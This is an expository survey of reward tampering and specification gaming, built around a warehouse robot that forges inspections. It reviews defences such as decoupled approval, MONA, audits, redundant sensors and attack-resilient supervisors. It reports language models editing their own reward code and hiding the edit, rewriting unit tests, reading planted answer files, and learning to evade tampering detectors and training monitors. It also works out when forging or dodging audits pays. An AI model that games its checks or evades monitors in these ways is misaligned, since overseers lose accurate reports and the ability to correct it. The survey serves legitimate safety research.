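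The model also becomes a possible target for tampering. Everitt and colleagues show that a TI-considering agent may have a goal to preserve its model, because a new one could change which behaviour earns reward. A TI-ignoring agent has no such goal, and no goal to corrupt the model, if the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. The paper derives these conclusions from causal diagrams and does not test them on trained agents.

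Another drawback of the proposal, for an external specification, is that the evidence now comes from inside the learner. The monitor could instead run its own model, using the robot's motor commands as well as the camera's reports. A model that tracked the robot's position would reject the photograph whenever the robot was away from the bench. But the agent might still have information that the monitor's model lacks, such as whether the inspector has gone to lunch.

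A reward function with access to every action could reward only one exact sequence of moves. Everitt and colleagues prove that such a function can rule out input tampering whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task. In their gridworld, it would reward the agent only for going up one step, going right one step and stopping. They consider this impractical because a designer who knows the right moves could program them directly.

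### Asking about an action the agent did not take

Decoupled approval lets the agent corrupt its feedback but changes which action the corrupted feedback reinforces. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) assume an overseer who gives action k in state s a score δ(s, k). The score accounts for long-term consequences, so the agent only has to choose the highest-scoring action at each step.

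In ordinary training, the score is for the action the agent has just taken. An action that corrupts the feedback therefore improves its own score. Decoupled approval draws two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out one of them, a, and asks for a score for the other, k. It then updates the policy's parameters θ by

θ ← θ + α × d̃ × ∇ log π(k | s)

where α is the step size and d̃ is the score as it arrives, possibly corrupted. The last factor is the direction in which the parameters must move to make k more likely.

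Suppose the overseer scores going to the bench at 1 and holding up the photograph at 0, and the agent currently chooses each half the time. A fault in the scoring program adds 5 to the score for any step in which the agent holds up the photograph.

| Action taken | Score for the bench | Score for the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the bench | 1 | 0 |
| Hold up the photograph | 6 | 5 |
| Average | 3.5 | 2.5 |

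An ordinary agent always asks about the action it took, so it receives 1 for the bench and 5 for the photograph, and learns to use the photograph. A decoupled agent receives the averages in the last row. These averages are too high, but the bench still scores 1 more than the photograph, as it does in the overseer's true scores.

The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the score at a given step, whichever action the agent asks about. In the expected update, this amount multiplies the average of ∇ log π(k | s), which is zero because the action probabilities always sum to 1. Corruption therefore doesn't change the expected update.

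Uesato and colleagues say this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails if an action raises only its own score, for example if the agent holds up a sign that persuades the overseer to accept photographs. If the sign adds 5 to scores for the photograph and nothing to scores for the bench, the averages in the example become 2.5 for the photograph and 1 for the bench, and the agent learns to use the photograph. If the agent chose the photograph only one time in ten, the photograph's average would be 0.5, and the agent would learn to choose the bench. They suspect that this rarity may protect decoupled agents in practice, but leave the analysis to future work.

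A 2020 experiment tested the method in REALab, a 3D simulator that stores feedback in the positions of blocks the agent can push or throw. The agent had to gather small apples and then unlock a room containing a large one. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
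| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, not stored in blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so 6% is a reasonable estimate of how often tampering happens by accident. Most of the improvement came from replacing long-term reward with approval. Agents trained on approval tampered when they came across a block but didn't go looking for one. Decoupling then removed more than half of the remaining tampering. The results average only two training runs per method, and the approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so they don't show how well the method would work if the overseer were mistaken.

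*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a later method from Google DeepMind, keeps the short-sighted training but drops the second action. The agent maximizes its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must not base this estimate on the action's actual effects. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent then has no incentive to control any later state or reward.

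The warehouse photograph appears at step 2 and earns reward at step 5, so a MONA agent would gain nothing from it unless the overseer approved of holding it up. But if the monitor gave a small reward as soon as the camera reported an inspection, the photograph would earn reward within a single step, and MONA does not prevent that. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. It also won't learn strategies that work well for reasons the overseer doesn't understand, which is partly why Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for early 2025 systems.

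In one of the MONA test environments, a small grid, the agent can block a camera and then score twice instead of once. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) summarizes the published results. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning used this exploit 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time, while MONA agents with perfect approval never used it and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

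Heath then replaced the perfect approval with classifiers trained to predict whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or to hacking. The best agent trained with these classifiers never exploited the camera but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it probably learned too little to do either behaviour. The absence of hacking is therefore weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

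### Rules that the agent cannot steer

Sometimes the monitor needs evidence about the rule as well as about events. Suppose only some parcels need inspection. The agent chooses which of two managers to ask first, and the monitor relies on that manager's answer about whether today's parcel needs inspection. The agent can ship sooner if the answer is no. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) define two properties that limit how far an agent can influence such an answer.

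They describe a learning process by the probability P(R | h) that it gives to each reward function R after a history h of actions and observations. The process is unriggable if the average of the reward functions, weighted by these probabilities, has the same expected value whatever policy the agent follows. It is uninfluenceable if

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

where the sum covers every possible environment μ. The agent's actions can help to reveal which environment it is in, but they can't change which reward function belongs to that environment.

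| What the two managers would answer | Property of the learning process |
|---|---|
| Both give the same answer | Uninfluenceable, and so also unriggable |
| Each answer is an independent coin toss | Unriggable, but the agent can influence it |
| One always says yes and the other always says no | Riggable |

In the second row, each answer has a 50% chance whichever manager the agent asks, but the agent's choice still decides the rule when the managers would disagree. Armstrong and colleagues give a chess example in which a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black. Its reward function normally favours the side it plays, but before the toss the agent can choose to swap the two reward functions. Each function still has a 50% chance of applying, so the process is unriggable. The agent swaps them anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

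Riggable processes produce stranger behaviour. In one gridworld, the agent asks a parent whether it should become a banker, which is worth 10, or a doctor, which is worth 1. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent collected the banker's money without asking. Because it still gave each career a probability of one half, it calculated its return as 4.9, but its return under the correct reward function was −0.1. In another version, the mother was certain to say "banker", but the agent still went to ask her before collecting the money, which reduced its return from 9.9 to 9.5.

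Armstrong and colleagues show that a designer can make any such process uninfluenceable by using the answer the agent would have received under a fixed default policy. In the warehouse, this could be what the manager would have written if the agent had been switched off that day. The agent might still persuade the manager to write something else, but that wouldn't change what the manager would have written with the agent off. The monitor must be able to estimate that answer reliably. The designer also gives up flexibility, because a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, as Armstrong and colleagues conclude.

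These properties suit facts that the agent is supposed to discover, such as which parcels need inspection, but not the proposition "inspected", which the agent is supposed to make true.

### Random audits and second sensors

A simpler remedy is to open some of the parcels at the dock and look for the seal. Suppose an audit catches a forged delivery with probability p, and the monitor then replaces the reward of 1 with a penalty of c. With a discount factor of 0.95, the forged delivery pays at step 5 and the honest one at step 10. The expected returns are:

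- forged delivery: 0.95⁴ × (1 − p(1 + c))
- honest delivery: 0.95⁹

Honesty therefore wins when p(1 + c) is greater than 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 0.226.

| Penalty c | Chance of catching a forgery must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0 (the agent only loses the reward) | 22.6% |
| 1 | 11.3% |
| 9 | 2.3% |

Larger penalties let the designer audit fewer parcels, but they also increase the reward lost to each wrong verdict. If audits wrongly penalize 2% of all honest deliveries, the average reward for an honest delivery falls to 0.8 at c = 9. At c = 49 it falls to 0, and the agent gets the same reward by shipping nothing.

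The calculation changes if the agent can affect the audit. Suppose the monitor audits 20% of deliveries and c is 1, which is normally more than enough to deter forgery. If the agent learns to attach a fake seal that passes more than about 43% of audits, the chance of catching a forgery drops below 11.3%, and forging again has a higher return than behaving honestly. Time spent attaching the seal also lowers the return. A fake seal that always passes but takes three steps to attach gives a return of 0.95⁷, or about 0.698, compared with 0.630 for behaving honestly. The advantage disappears if attaching the seal takes five steps.

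The problem is worse if the agent can tell in advance which deliveries the auditor will check. It can then be honest on those and forge the rest, for an average return of 0.2 × 0.630 + 0.8 × 0.815, or about 0.778. It never incurs the penalty, so increasing c has no effect. The designer can prevent this by choosing parcels at random only after they reach the dock, using a draw that the agent can neither predict nor influence. The auditor also has to look at the parcel itself, because the camera's saved images would contain the same photograph.

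Uesato and colleagues found that a check can stop working once an agent trains against it. They trained a neural network to detect tampering with the blocks, and it caught every episode of tampering by a separate agent trained with ordinary rewards. They then trained a new agent with a penalty for suspected tampering and ended the episode whenever the detector put the probability of tampering above 50%. The new agent tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without triggering the detector. It had learned to move two blocks alternately, a little at a time, instead of moving one block all the way.

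One proposal is to use a detector to decide whether to deploy an agent, and to keep the detector's verdicts out of the reward so that training doesn't teach the agent to evade it. A designer who uses audit penalties in training should therefore keep a different kind of check for the deployment decision.

A second sensor checks every delivery, as an audit would. Suppose the photograph fools one camera 90% of the time, and a failed attempt earns no reward. Forging has a higher expected reward than honest behavior if it works more than 77% of the time, so one camera is not enough. If the monitor requires two cameras to report the inspection, and their errors are independent, the photograph works 81% of the time, which is still above the threshold. With three cameras it works 73% of the time, and honest behavior has the higher expected reward.

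But each camera may also miss real inspections. If each misses 5%, an honest delivery passes all three only 86% of the time. This lowers the threshold from 77% to about 66%, so using the photograph becomes worthwhile again. Cameras of the same kind are likely to make the same mistakes, so the second and third may add little. A different kind of record, such as a log from the machine that prints the seals, would probably help more than another camera.

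### When a supervisor can still enforce the rule

Control engineers have worked out how much independent evidence a system needs when an attacker may have corrupted some of that evidence. In the theory of discrete-event systems, a supervisor is a program that reads reports of events and disables certain other events, much as the warehouse shield keeps the dock door locked. In *Supervisory Control of Discrete-event Systems under Attacks*, Wakaiki, Tabuada and Hespanha (2017) ask when a supervisor can enforce a rule exactly, allowing every legal sequence of events and no illegal one, if it faces one of several possible attackers and doesn't know which.

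They prove that this is possible if and only if two conditions hold:

- **Controllability:** no event outside the supervisor's control can turn a legal sequence into an illegal one. An unstoppable conveyor belt carrying an uninspected parcel would violate this.
- **Observability under attack:** if two legal sequences could produce the same reports, possibly under different attackers, then no next event is legal after one and illegal after the other.

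The warehouse with a single corruptible camera fails the second condition, because a real inspection and a photograph can produce the same reports.

If each attacker can only insert or delete reports from certain sensors, the second condition is simple to test. For every pair of possible attackers, the designer ignores the sensors that either could corrupt and checks whether the remaining reports are enough. The test uses pairs even when there is only one attacker, because the supervisor has to distinguish a real event hidden by one possible attacker from a false event created by another.

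Suppose a camera, a seal printer and the inspector's badge reader each record every inspection before the parcel can leave the bench, and the agent may have corrupted any one of them. Ignoring any two leaves a third that separates inspected parcels from uninspected ones, so a supervisor can tolerate the corruption. With only the camera and the badge reader, ignoring both leaves no record, and if the camera records an inspection and the badge reader doesn't, either could be wrong. Wakaiki and colleagues give an example in which an intruder breaks into a computer system in several stages, each with its own security log. There too, a supervisor that tolerates one corrupted log exists only if there are at least three logs. By the same test, tolerating k corrupted sensors in the warehouse takes 2k + 1 sensors in total.

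Two sensors are enough if the designer only wants to stop uninspected shipments. The supervisor can keep the door locked unless both report an inspection, so corrupting one sensor is not enough to open it. A corrupted sensor can still block inspected shipments, but an agent rewarded for shipping has little reason to cause this.

*Deterministic and Nonblocking Supervisory Control of Discrete Event Systems under Cyber Attacks* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats these two aims separately. The large language is the set of event sequences that could happen under some attack, and for safety it must contain only legal ones. The small language is the set of sequences that remain possible under every attack, and it must include the tasks the system has to perform. *Supervisory Control of Discrete Event Systems for Small Language Under Cyber Attacks* (2025) studies the small language when an attacker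 can corrupt commands as well as sensors.

A designer usually wants both guarantees, but Lin and colleagues point out that the supervisor that gives one may not give the other. They prove exactly when a single supervisor can make the two sets equal. They also give the conditions under which the system can always finish its task, whatever the attacker does. The earlier paper *On Decidability of Existence of Nonblocking Supervisors Resilient to Smart Sensor Attacks* (2020) shows that an algorithm can always determine whether there is a supervisor that resists the class of sensor attacks studied and never prevents the system from finishing its task.

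All these results need a finite model of the system and a description of what the attacker can do. Lin and colleagues describe the attacker by listing the sequences of reports it could substitute for the true report of each vulnerable event. For the warehouse, the list for "parcel moved" would include "parcel moved, inspected". A designer who knows nothing about the attacker has to allow every possible sequence, but longer lists make it less likely that a suitable supervisor exists.

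A learning agent makes such a list hard to complete. If the agent discovers how to copy the inspector's badge, it can corrupt two of the three sensors, and a guarantee that assumed it could corrupt only one no longer applies. When no supervisor meets the conditions, Lin and colleagues suggest learning more about the attacker, which shortens the lists, or restricting what the system may do. For instance, the warehouse could hold every parcel until a person has opened it. Wakaiki and colleagues conjecture that in some of these cases the best supervisor would act partly at random and succeed only with some probability, as a random audit does.

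## Testing a system, and what tests of language models have found

The control theory results start from a list of the reports an attacker can falsify. For a working system, someone has to write that list and then check whether the agent does anything that isn't on it.

### Five steps, applied to the warehouse

A designer needs to know what the agent could tamper with, whether it would gain by tampering, and whether it tampers in practice. For the warehouse, the assessment might look like this.

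| Step | Result for the warehouse |
|---|---|
| List the protected parts and who can write to them | The update program can write to the rules, and the monitor to its stored state and reward output. The agent has no account on the monitor's computer. |
| Trace every path from an action to a label | The agent can cause "inspected" by using the bench or by holding up a photograph. It can avoid "shipped" by using the fire exit. |
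| Compare the cost of the true event with the cost of its label | The honest route gets "inspected" at step 7, the photograph at step 2. The photograph pays if it works more than 77% of the time. |
| Give the agent a harmless opportunity to tamper | In a closed-off warehouse with empty parcels, the designer leaves a photograph near the shelf and logs whether the agent shows it to the camera. |
| Measure the labels against an independent record | Someone opens a random sample of parcels at the dock and counts the reported inspections that left no seal. |

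The list of everything with write access to the rules has to include programs as well as people. An agent that can send a file to the program that installs rule updates can write to the rules without an account on the monitor's computer.

Paths are easiest to trace backwards from each label. The designer works out what the sensor responds to, then which actions could produce or prevent it. The camera responds to a pattern of light, so any action that produces that pattern is a path to the label "inspected".

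The comparison between the honest route and the photograph should include times when the bench is out of order. If that is half the time, the honest route succeeds only half the time, and the agent does better with the photograph if it works more than about 39% of the time.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) describes a general method for giving an agent a harmless opportunity to cheat. The designer plants such opportunities in a wrapper program that handles everything the agent does. In the paper's word games and puzzles, for example, a file in a simulated file system holds the answer, and the wrapper records when a model opens it. Nobody has to judge afterwards whether the model cheated, but the wrapper misses any cheating that the designer didn't plan for.

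Tests can also miss rare tampering. If the agent doesn't tamper in n independent runs, the designer can be 95% confident only that its rate of tampering is below about 3/n. After 100 runs without tampering, that limit is 3%, so an agent that ships 10,000 parcels might still forge almost 300 inspections.

The independent record should cover the trained agent's own behaviour. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of verifiers, the programs and models that check language models' answers and supply their reward. They recommend measuring a verifier's errors on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, and tracking an accurate reward alongside the one used for training. If 2 of 200 opened parcels lack a seal in the first week of training and 120 of 200 in the last, the designer could run a scripted, honest robot past the same camera. If the camera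 is still accurate for that robot, the agent has probably learned to fool the camera.

*SimHack* (2026) keeps such a record for programming problems. It uses tests held out from the model to help sort each answer into "hack", "correct" or "other", regardless of the reward the answer earned. Before training, it also samples up to 1,024 answers per problem to estimate how often the model already cheats.

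Even when the labels are accurate, an agent can satisfy a rule that had no effect on its behavior. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) proposes a check in which an auditor replaces an event in the formula with "false" and tests whether the agent's successful traces still satisfy it. Replacing "inspected" turns the rule G(arrived → F inspected) into G ¬arrived. An agent that keeps the loading bay door shut satisfies both versions, so the inspection requirement never affected what it did. The check assumes the labels are correct, so it can't detect that the inspection was forged with a photograph. No trace satisfies the main warehouse formula once "inspected" is replaced with "false", so the audit would count the forged inspection as one that mattered.

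### Feedback the agent can pick up

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built REALab, the 3D simulator in which Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval. Agents in REALab can cheat through its simulated physics, while the language-model agents in more recent tests can usually cheat through files.

An ordinary simulator passes the reward directly to the agent. In REALab, a program called the feedback provider calculates the reward and stores it as the distance between a base block and a second block, and the agent learns from whatever distance it reads. Suppose the base block starts at position 10. To store a reward of 1, the provider puts the second block at 11. If the agent pushes the second block to 16, it reads a reward of 6 until the provider next moves that block. If the agent pushes the base block to 5 instead, every later reading is 5 too high, because the provider still places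 the second block relative to position 10.

Other blocks store measurements that the provider needs, such as the score so far. Moving these blocks is input tampering, while moving the reward blocks is specification editing because it changes the reward output.

A standard Markov decision process can't represent either kind of tampering because its reward function both defines the task and supplies the agent's feedback. If carrying a block away increased r(s, a, s′), then carrying blocks away would simply be part of the task. Kumar and colleagues separate the two roles by extending the corrupt-reward process of Everitt and colleagues. The agent takes an action in state S and can also send a query K. The provider answers with the true feedback D = δ(S, K), but the agent receives

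D̃ = c(S′, K, D)

where S′ is the new state, including the positions of the blocks, and c is the corruption function. A separate reward function defines the task and scores the agent, which never observes it.

In the apple-gathering task, the agent trained on ordinary rewards ignored the apples and carried the blocks off. The agent trained on approval tampered only when it came close to a block. A third agent learned by copying the actions a demonstrator chose, which it read from the blocks. It gathered apples and left the blocks alone, although it could in theory have made the demonstrations easier to copy by fixing the blocks in one position.

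Kumar and colleagues measure tampering by comparing the value the provider stored with the value the agent read. An agent can also knock a block by accident, and they have no principled way to tell this from deliberate tampering, so they compare each agent's corruption and true return with those of a baseline agent.

The REALab paper describes its platform as a "unit test", meaning that an agent that tampers there should worry its designer, but one that passes may still tamper elsewhere. Agents could finish the tasks without discovering that the blocks moved. When the blocks were too far from the apples, agents didn't explore enough to discover this, so the researchers had to adjust the distance. The warehouse test has the same weakness. If the agent never comes across the photograph, the absence of tampering doesn't show how it would behave if it did.

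### Models that edited their tests or reward code

In 2024, Anthropic trained language models on a series of tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat. Early tasks rewarded a model for agreeing with the user's political views, which is gaming. A later one let it alter a checklist to make unfinished work appear finished, which is input tampering if the reward is based on the checklist. The final task, which Anthropic used only for testing, gave the model access to a copy of its own reward code.

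The model edited its reward code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In 7 of those trials, it also altered a file to hide the edit. A model trained only to be helpful never tried to edit the code in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Adding training for harmlessness did not significantly change the rate of editing. Training the model not to flatter users reduced the rate substantially, but not to zero.

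Anthropic had deliberately rewarded dishonesty in the earlier tasks, told the model that it was in training and given it a private space to plan. The result shows that editing can develop from milder cheating, but the rate is weak evidence of how often models trained in other ways would do it. At that rate, a tester would need about 2,200 trials for a 95% chance of seeing even one edit.

Editing can become much more common when a model has write access during training. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems. An answer earned 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing every test. The models could rewrite the test function, though nothing in the prompt suggested it.

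The models tried to rewrite the tests in many of their answers from the first training step. Most attempts failed because they wrote new tests that their own solutions couldn't pass. After about ten steps the models mostly went back to attempting the problems, and after about 25 they returned to rewriting the tests and succeeded. This pattern appeared in all five repetitions for both models. According to Gupta and Joshi, Phi-4-mini ended up cheating 99.9% of the time and solving 1.2% of problems. The models tried tampering almost at once, so the objection that an agent is unlikely to stumble on it has little force here.

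According to Wu and Tang, the models went back to cheating because they earned too little reward from honest solutions. With easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never went back to rewriting tests, but Llama did go back. When the researchers limited how many correct answers could contribute to each training update, both models returned to cheating sooner.

The training algorithm helps to explain this. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares several answers to the same problem and reinforces each in proportion to

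(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If 16 answers all compile and only one, which rewrote the tests, gets the extra 3 points, that answer's value in this formula is about 3.9. If eight honest answers also pass, its value falls to about 0.9, and training reinforces each of them as strongly as the one that rewrote the tests. In the warehouse, an unreliable inspection bench would likewise mean that honest work rarely earned reward.

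*Countdown-Code* (2026) makes it easy to measure the gap between reported and true reward. A model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and it can write to both the solution file and the test file. A separate calculation checks the expression, and a wrong answer that passes the tests counts as cheating. Gupta and Joshi report that two of eight models learned to edit the tests through reinforcement learning alone. Researchers also trained six models to imitate recorded solutions, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six then began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed.

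*Right in the Right Way* (2026) found that training on the test result alone also quickly led to cheating in this environment. Adding a learned reward for resembling human demonstrations kept cheating low, even though 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating, and accuracy was nearly as high as with training on the true reward.

Developers can block the most direct route to tampering by running the tests outside the model's workspace. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes grading each code change in a separate environment, so that nothing the model alters in its own workspace can affect the grader. The developers also removed later project history that might have revealed the solution. A second model still examined passing submissions, and those it classified as successful hacks received no reward.

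Such a check is still needed with isolation because tests can accept wrong code. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. For 28.5% of the sampled tasks, repeated attempts found an incorrect change that passed the tests. Protecting the test files also doesn't protect everything the tests read. In one case in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), the system would have undone any edits to the tests before scoring, but the model supplied a missing file that the tests relied on, which is closer to input tampering.

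### Answers left within reach

A model can also cheat without changing anything. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) added a folder containing the reference solution and hidden tests to each of 89 command-line and programming tasks. The system logged any access to these files. They ran five models under five prompts, for a total of 2,225 runs. The table shows the percentage of completed runs in which the model accessed the files.

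| Model | No warning | Avoid unintended solutions | Avoid an information leak | Don't access solutions or tests | Don't read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

This is gaming, since the tests are intact and correctly accept a copied solution. Roth and colleagues consider the second column the most realistic, because a designer can ask a model not to cheat but usually can't name a flaw nobody has found. That general request roughly halved the rate for four of the models. Models also opened the files more often on harder tasks, and half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of a run.

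The rates without a warning need careful interpretation because the folder's introductory note described the files but did not forbid reading them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. In the log, this run counts the same as one in which a model silently copies the solution.

Results also vary between tests. Roth and colleagues ran all the models except Gemini on two benchmarks from 2025. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions, the models wrote code to fit the tests on 78% to 100% of tasks. On EvilGenie, another programming benchmark, they cheated at most 2% of the time. Of the four models, GLM-5.2 cheated most often on the planted files and least often on ImpossibleBench.

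The earlier game-based version tested 12 models on 21 games. On average, models exploited planted bugs in 34.8% of runs and opened the answer file in 12.7%. GPT-5.4 never opened the answer file but exploited bugs in 28% of runs. So a designer who gives the warehouse agent a photograph and sees no tampering shouldn't conclude that it would also avoid the fire exit.

In a separate experiment, Roth and colleagues had three models play ten word games in a row, with memory of the earlier games. The models often played several games before opening the answer file, and a model that had opened it once almost always did so again. Tests that reset the agent after each short task could miss this pattern.

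### Penalizing cheating during training

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (November 2026), Wong, Engels and Nanda tested whether a second monitor can stop a model from learning to cheat. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, in three environments and repeated each experiment ten times.

| Environment | What earns reward | How the model can cheat | Kind |
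|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Passing the tests | Replacing the test function | Specification editing |
| Medical chat | Agreeing with a doctor's answer, or half as much for agreeing with a mistaken patient | Agreeing with the patient | Specification gaming |
| Biographies | Detail, accuracy and quality | Adding many invented facts | Specification gaming |

One monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The other was a larger language model that acted as a judge and read only the answer. In the basic setup, the model lost reward whenever a monitor flagged its answer.

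The model learned to cheat in all ten programming runs without a monitor, and in most runs with the basic probe or judge. It learned to produce answers that the monitors missed, so the monitors' accuracy before training poorly predicted how well they worked during training.

For comparison, the researchers built artificial monitors that started with the correct verdicts and reversed some at random. Those with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. The model could not exploit the random errors because it could not learn when they would occur.

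A random monitor can work because of how the rewards are set. An answer that compiles earns 0.5, passing the tests adds 3, and being flagged subtracts 3. With a 90% accurate monitor, a cheating answer earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average, while an honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. Honesty has the higher expected reward only if the monitor is more than 82.5% accurate. If the model could solve half the problems, the threshold would be 75%.

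On the easiest problems, 60% of the unmonitored runs learned to cheat, compared with 100% on the hardest, and cheating began about 70 steps later. Stronger judges stayed more reliable during training, though all the judges had similar accuracy beforehand. Larger or more frequent penalties suppressed more cheating but strengthened the incentive to learn behavior the monitor missed. When the monitor was a probe, dropping flagged answers from training instead of penalizing them partly avoided this effect.

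Wong and colleagues then combined these changes in the other two environments. In medical chat, the improved probe and judge each reduced agreement with mistaken patients by more than 22 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the faulty reward. In the biography task, the improved judge reduced cheating by 86 points, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9. The experiments used one small model and loopholes the researchers already had labels for, so a designer facing an unknown flaw should expect smaller reductions.

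### What carries over to a finite-state monitor

The results on models editing tests apply most directly to reward machines. A reward machine's table is a file, like a set of tests, so a model that can overwrite the tests can also overwrite the table. Writing the rule as an automaton does not prevent this, but running the rule or the tests on a separate computer helps.

Models can also game an exact checker, because its criteria can be incomplete. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic task in which models were meant to work out a general rule, but the checker tested only the labels they predicted. On up to 74% of hard tasks, one trained model listed the labels instead of finding a rule. They make the same point about Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The checker guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to make sure that the statement matches the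 intended problem.

The results on model judges are evidence about labelling functions that use a language model, such as one that reads an inspection report and decides whether to output "inspected". Persuasive wording in the report could affect that decision, but it can't affect how the reward machine then looks up its next state in a table. The results are much weaker evidence about a detector such as a barcode scanner.

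The difference between random errors and errors the agent can trigger probably applies to any detector. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions still reached 72% accuracy in mathematics, compared with 76% without errors. In another, a checker wrongly accepted any answer with a particular property the model could easily produce, and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The model did not learn to exploit a similar flaw that worked only half the time. The warehouse camera's bad spot and the photograph both cause errors that an agent can learn to trigger.

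These percentages don't apply to agents trained with reward machines. They vary widely between models, prompts and benchmarks, and most of these graders score a finished answer, while a reward machine scores a sequence of events. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, which is a narrow basis for predicting how often other agents would tamper.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

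No published experiment appears to test a capable learner that can affect a reward machine's sensors and is rewarded according to the labels they report. Several experiments come close. For example, *PrefixGuard* (2026) runs LTLf monitors with two to four states on records of language-model agents at work, but uses them only to give warnings.

| Work | Learner | Finite-state rule | What is missing |
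|---|---|---|---|
| Nodari | Small gridworld agents | Reward machine | An outside program falsified the labels, and only after training |
| Li and colleagues | Small agents in simulated worlds | Reward machine | The training reward came from the true events |
| Bacchiani | Agents that learn a table of values | LTLf formula | The labels were always accurate |
| *PrefixGuard* | Language-model agents | LTLf monitor | The monitor supplied no reward |
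| Kumar and colleagues | Agents in a 3D world | None | The feedback had no automaton behind it |
| *CriticHack* | A robot policy | None | A reward model scored the images directly |

Recent work on reward machines, such as that of Parac and colleagues, mostly treats false labels as random noise, which an agent cannot cause on purpose.

Researchers could test this directly in a simulated warehouse, with a language-model agent controlling a robot, the reward machine on another computer, and a camera that a photograph sometimes fools. The simulator would log the true inspections. Moving the bench closer or further away would change how reliable the photograph must be to yield more reward than inspecting. The researchers could then see whether the trained agent switches to the photograph at the calculated threshold.
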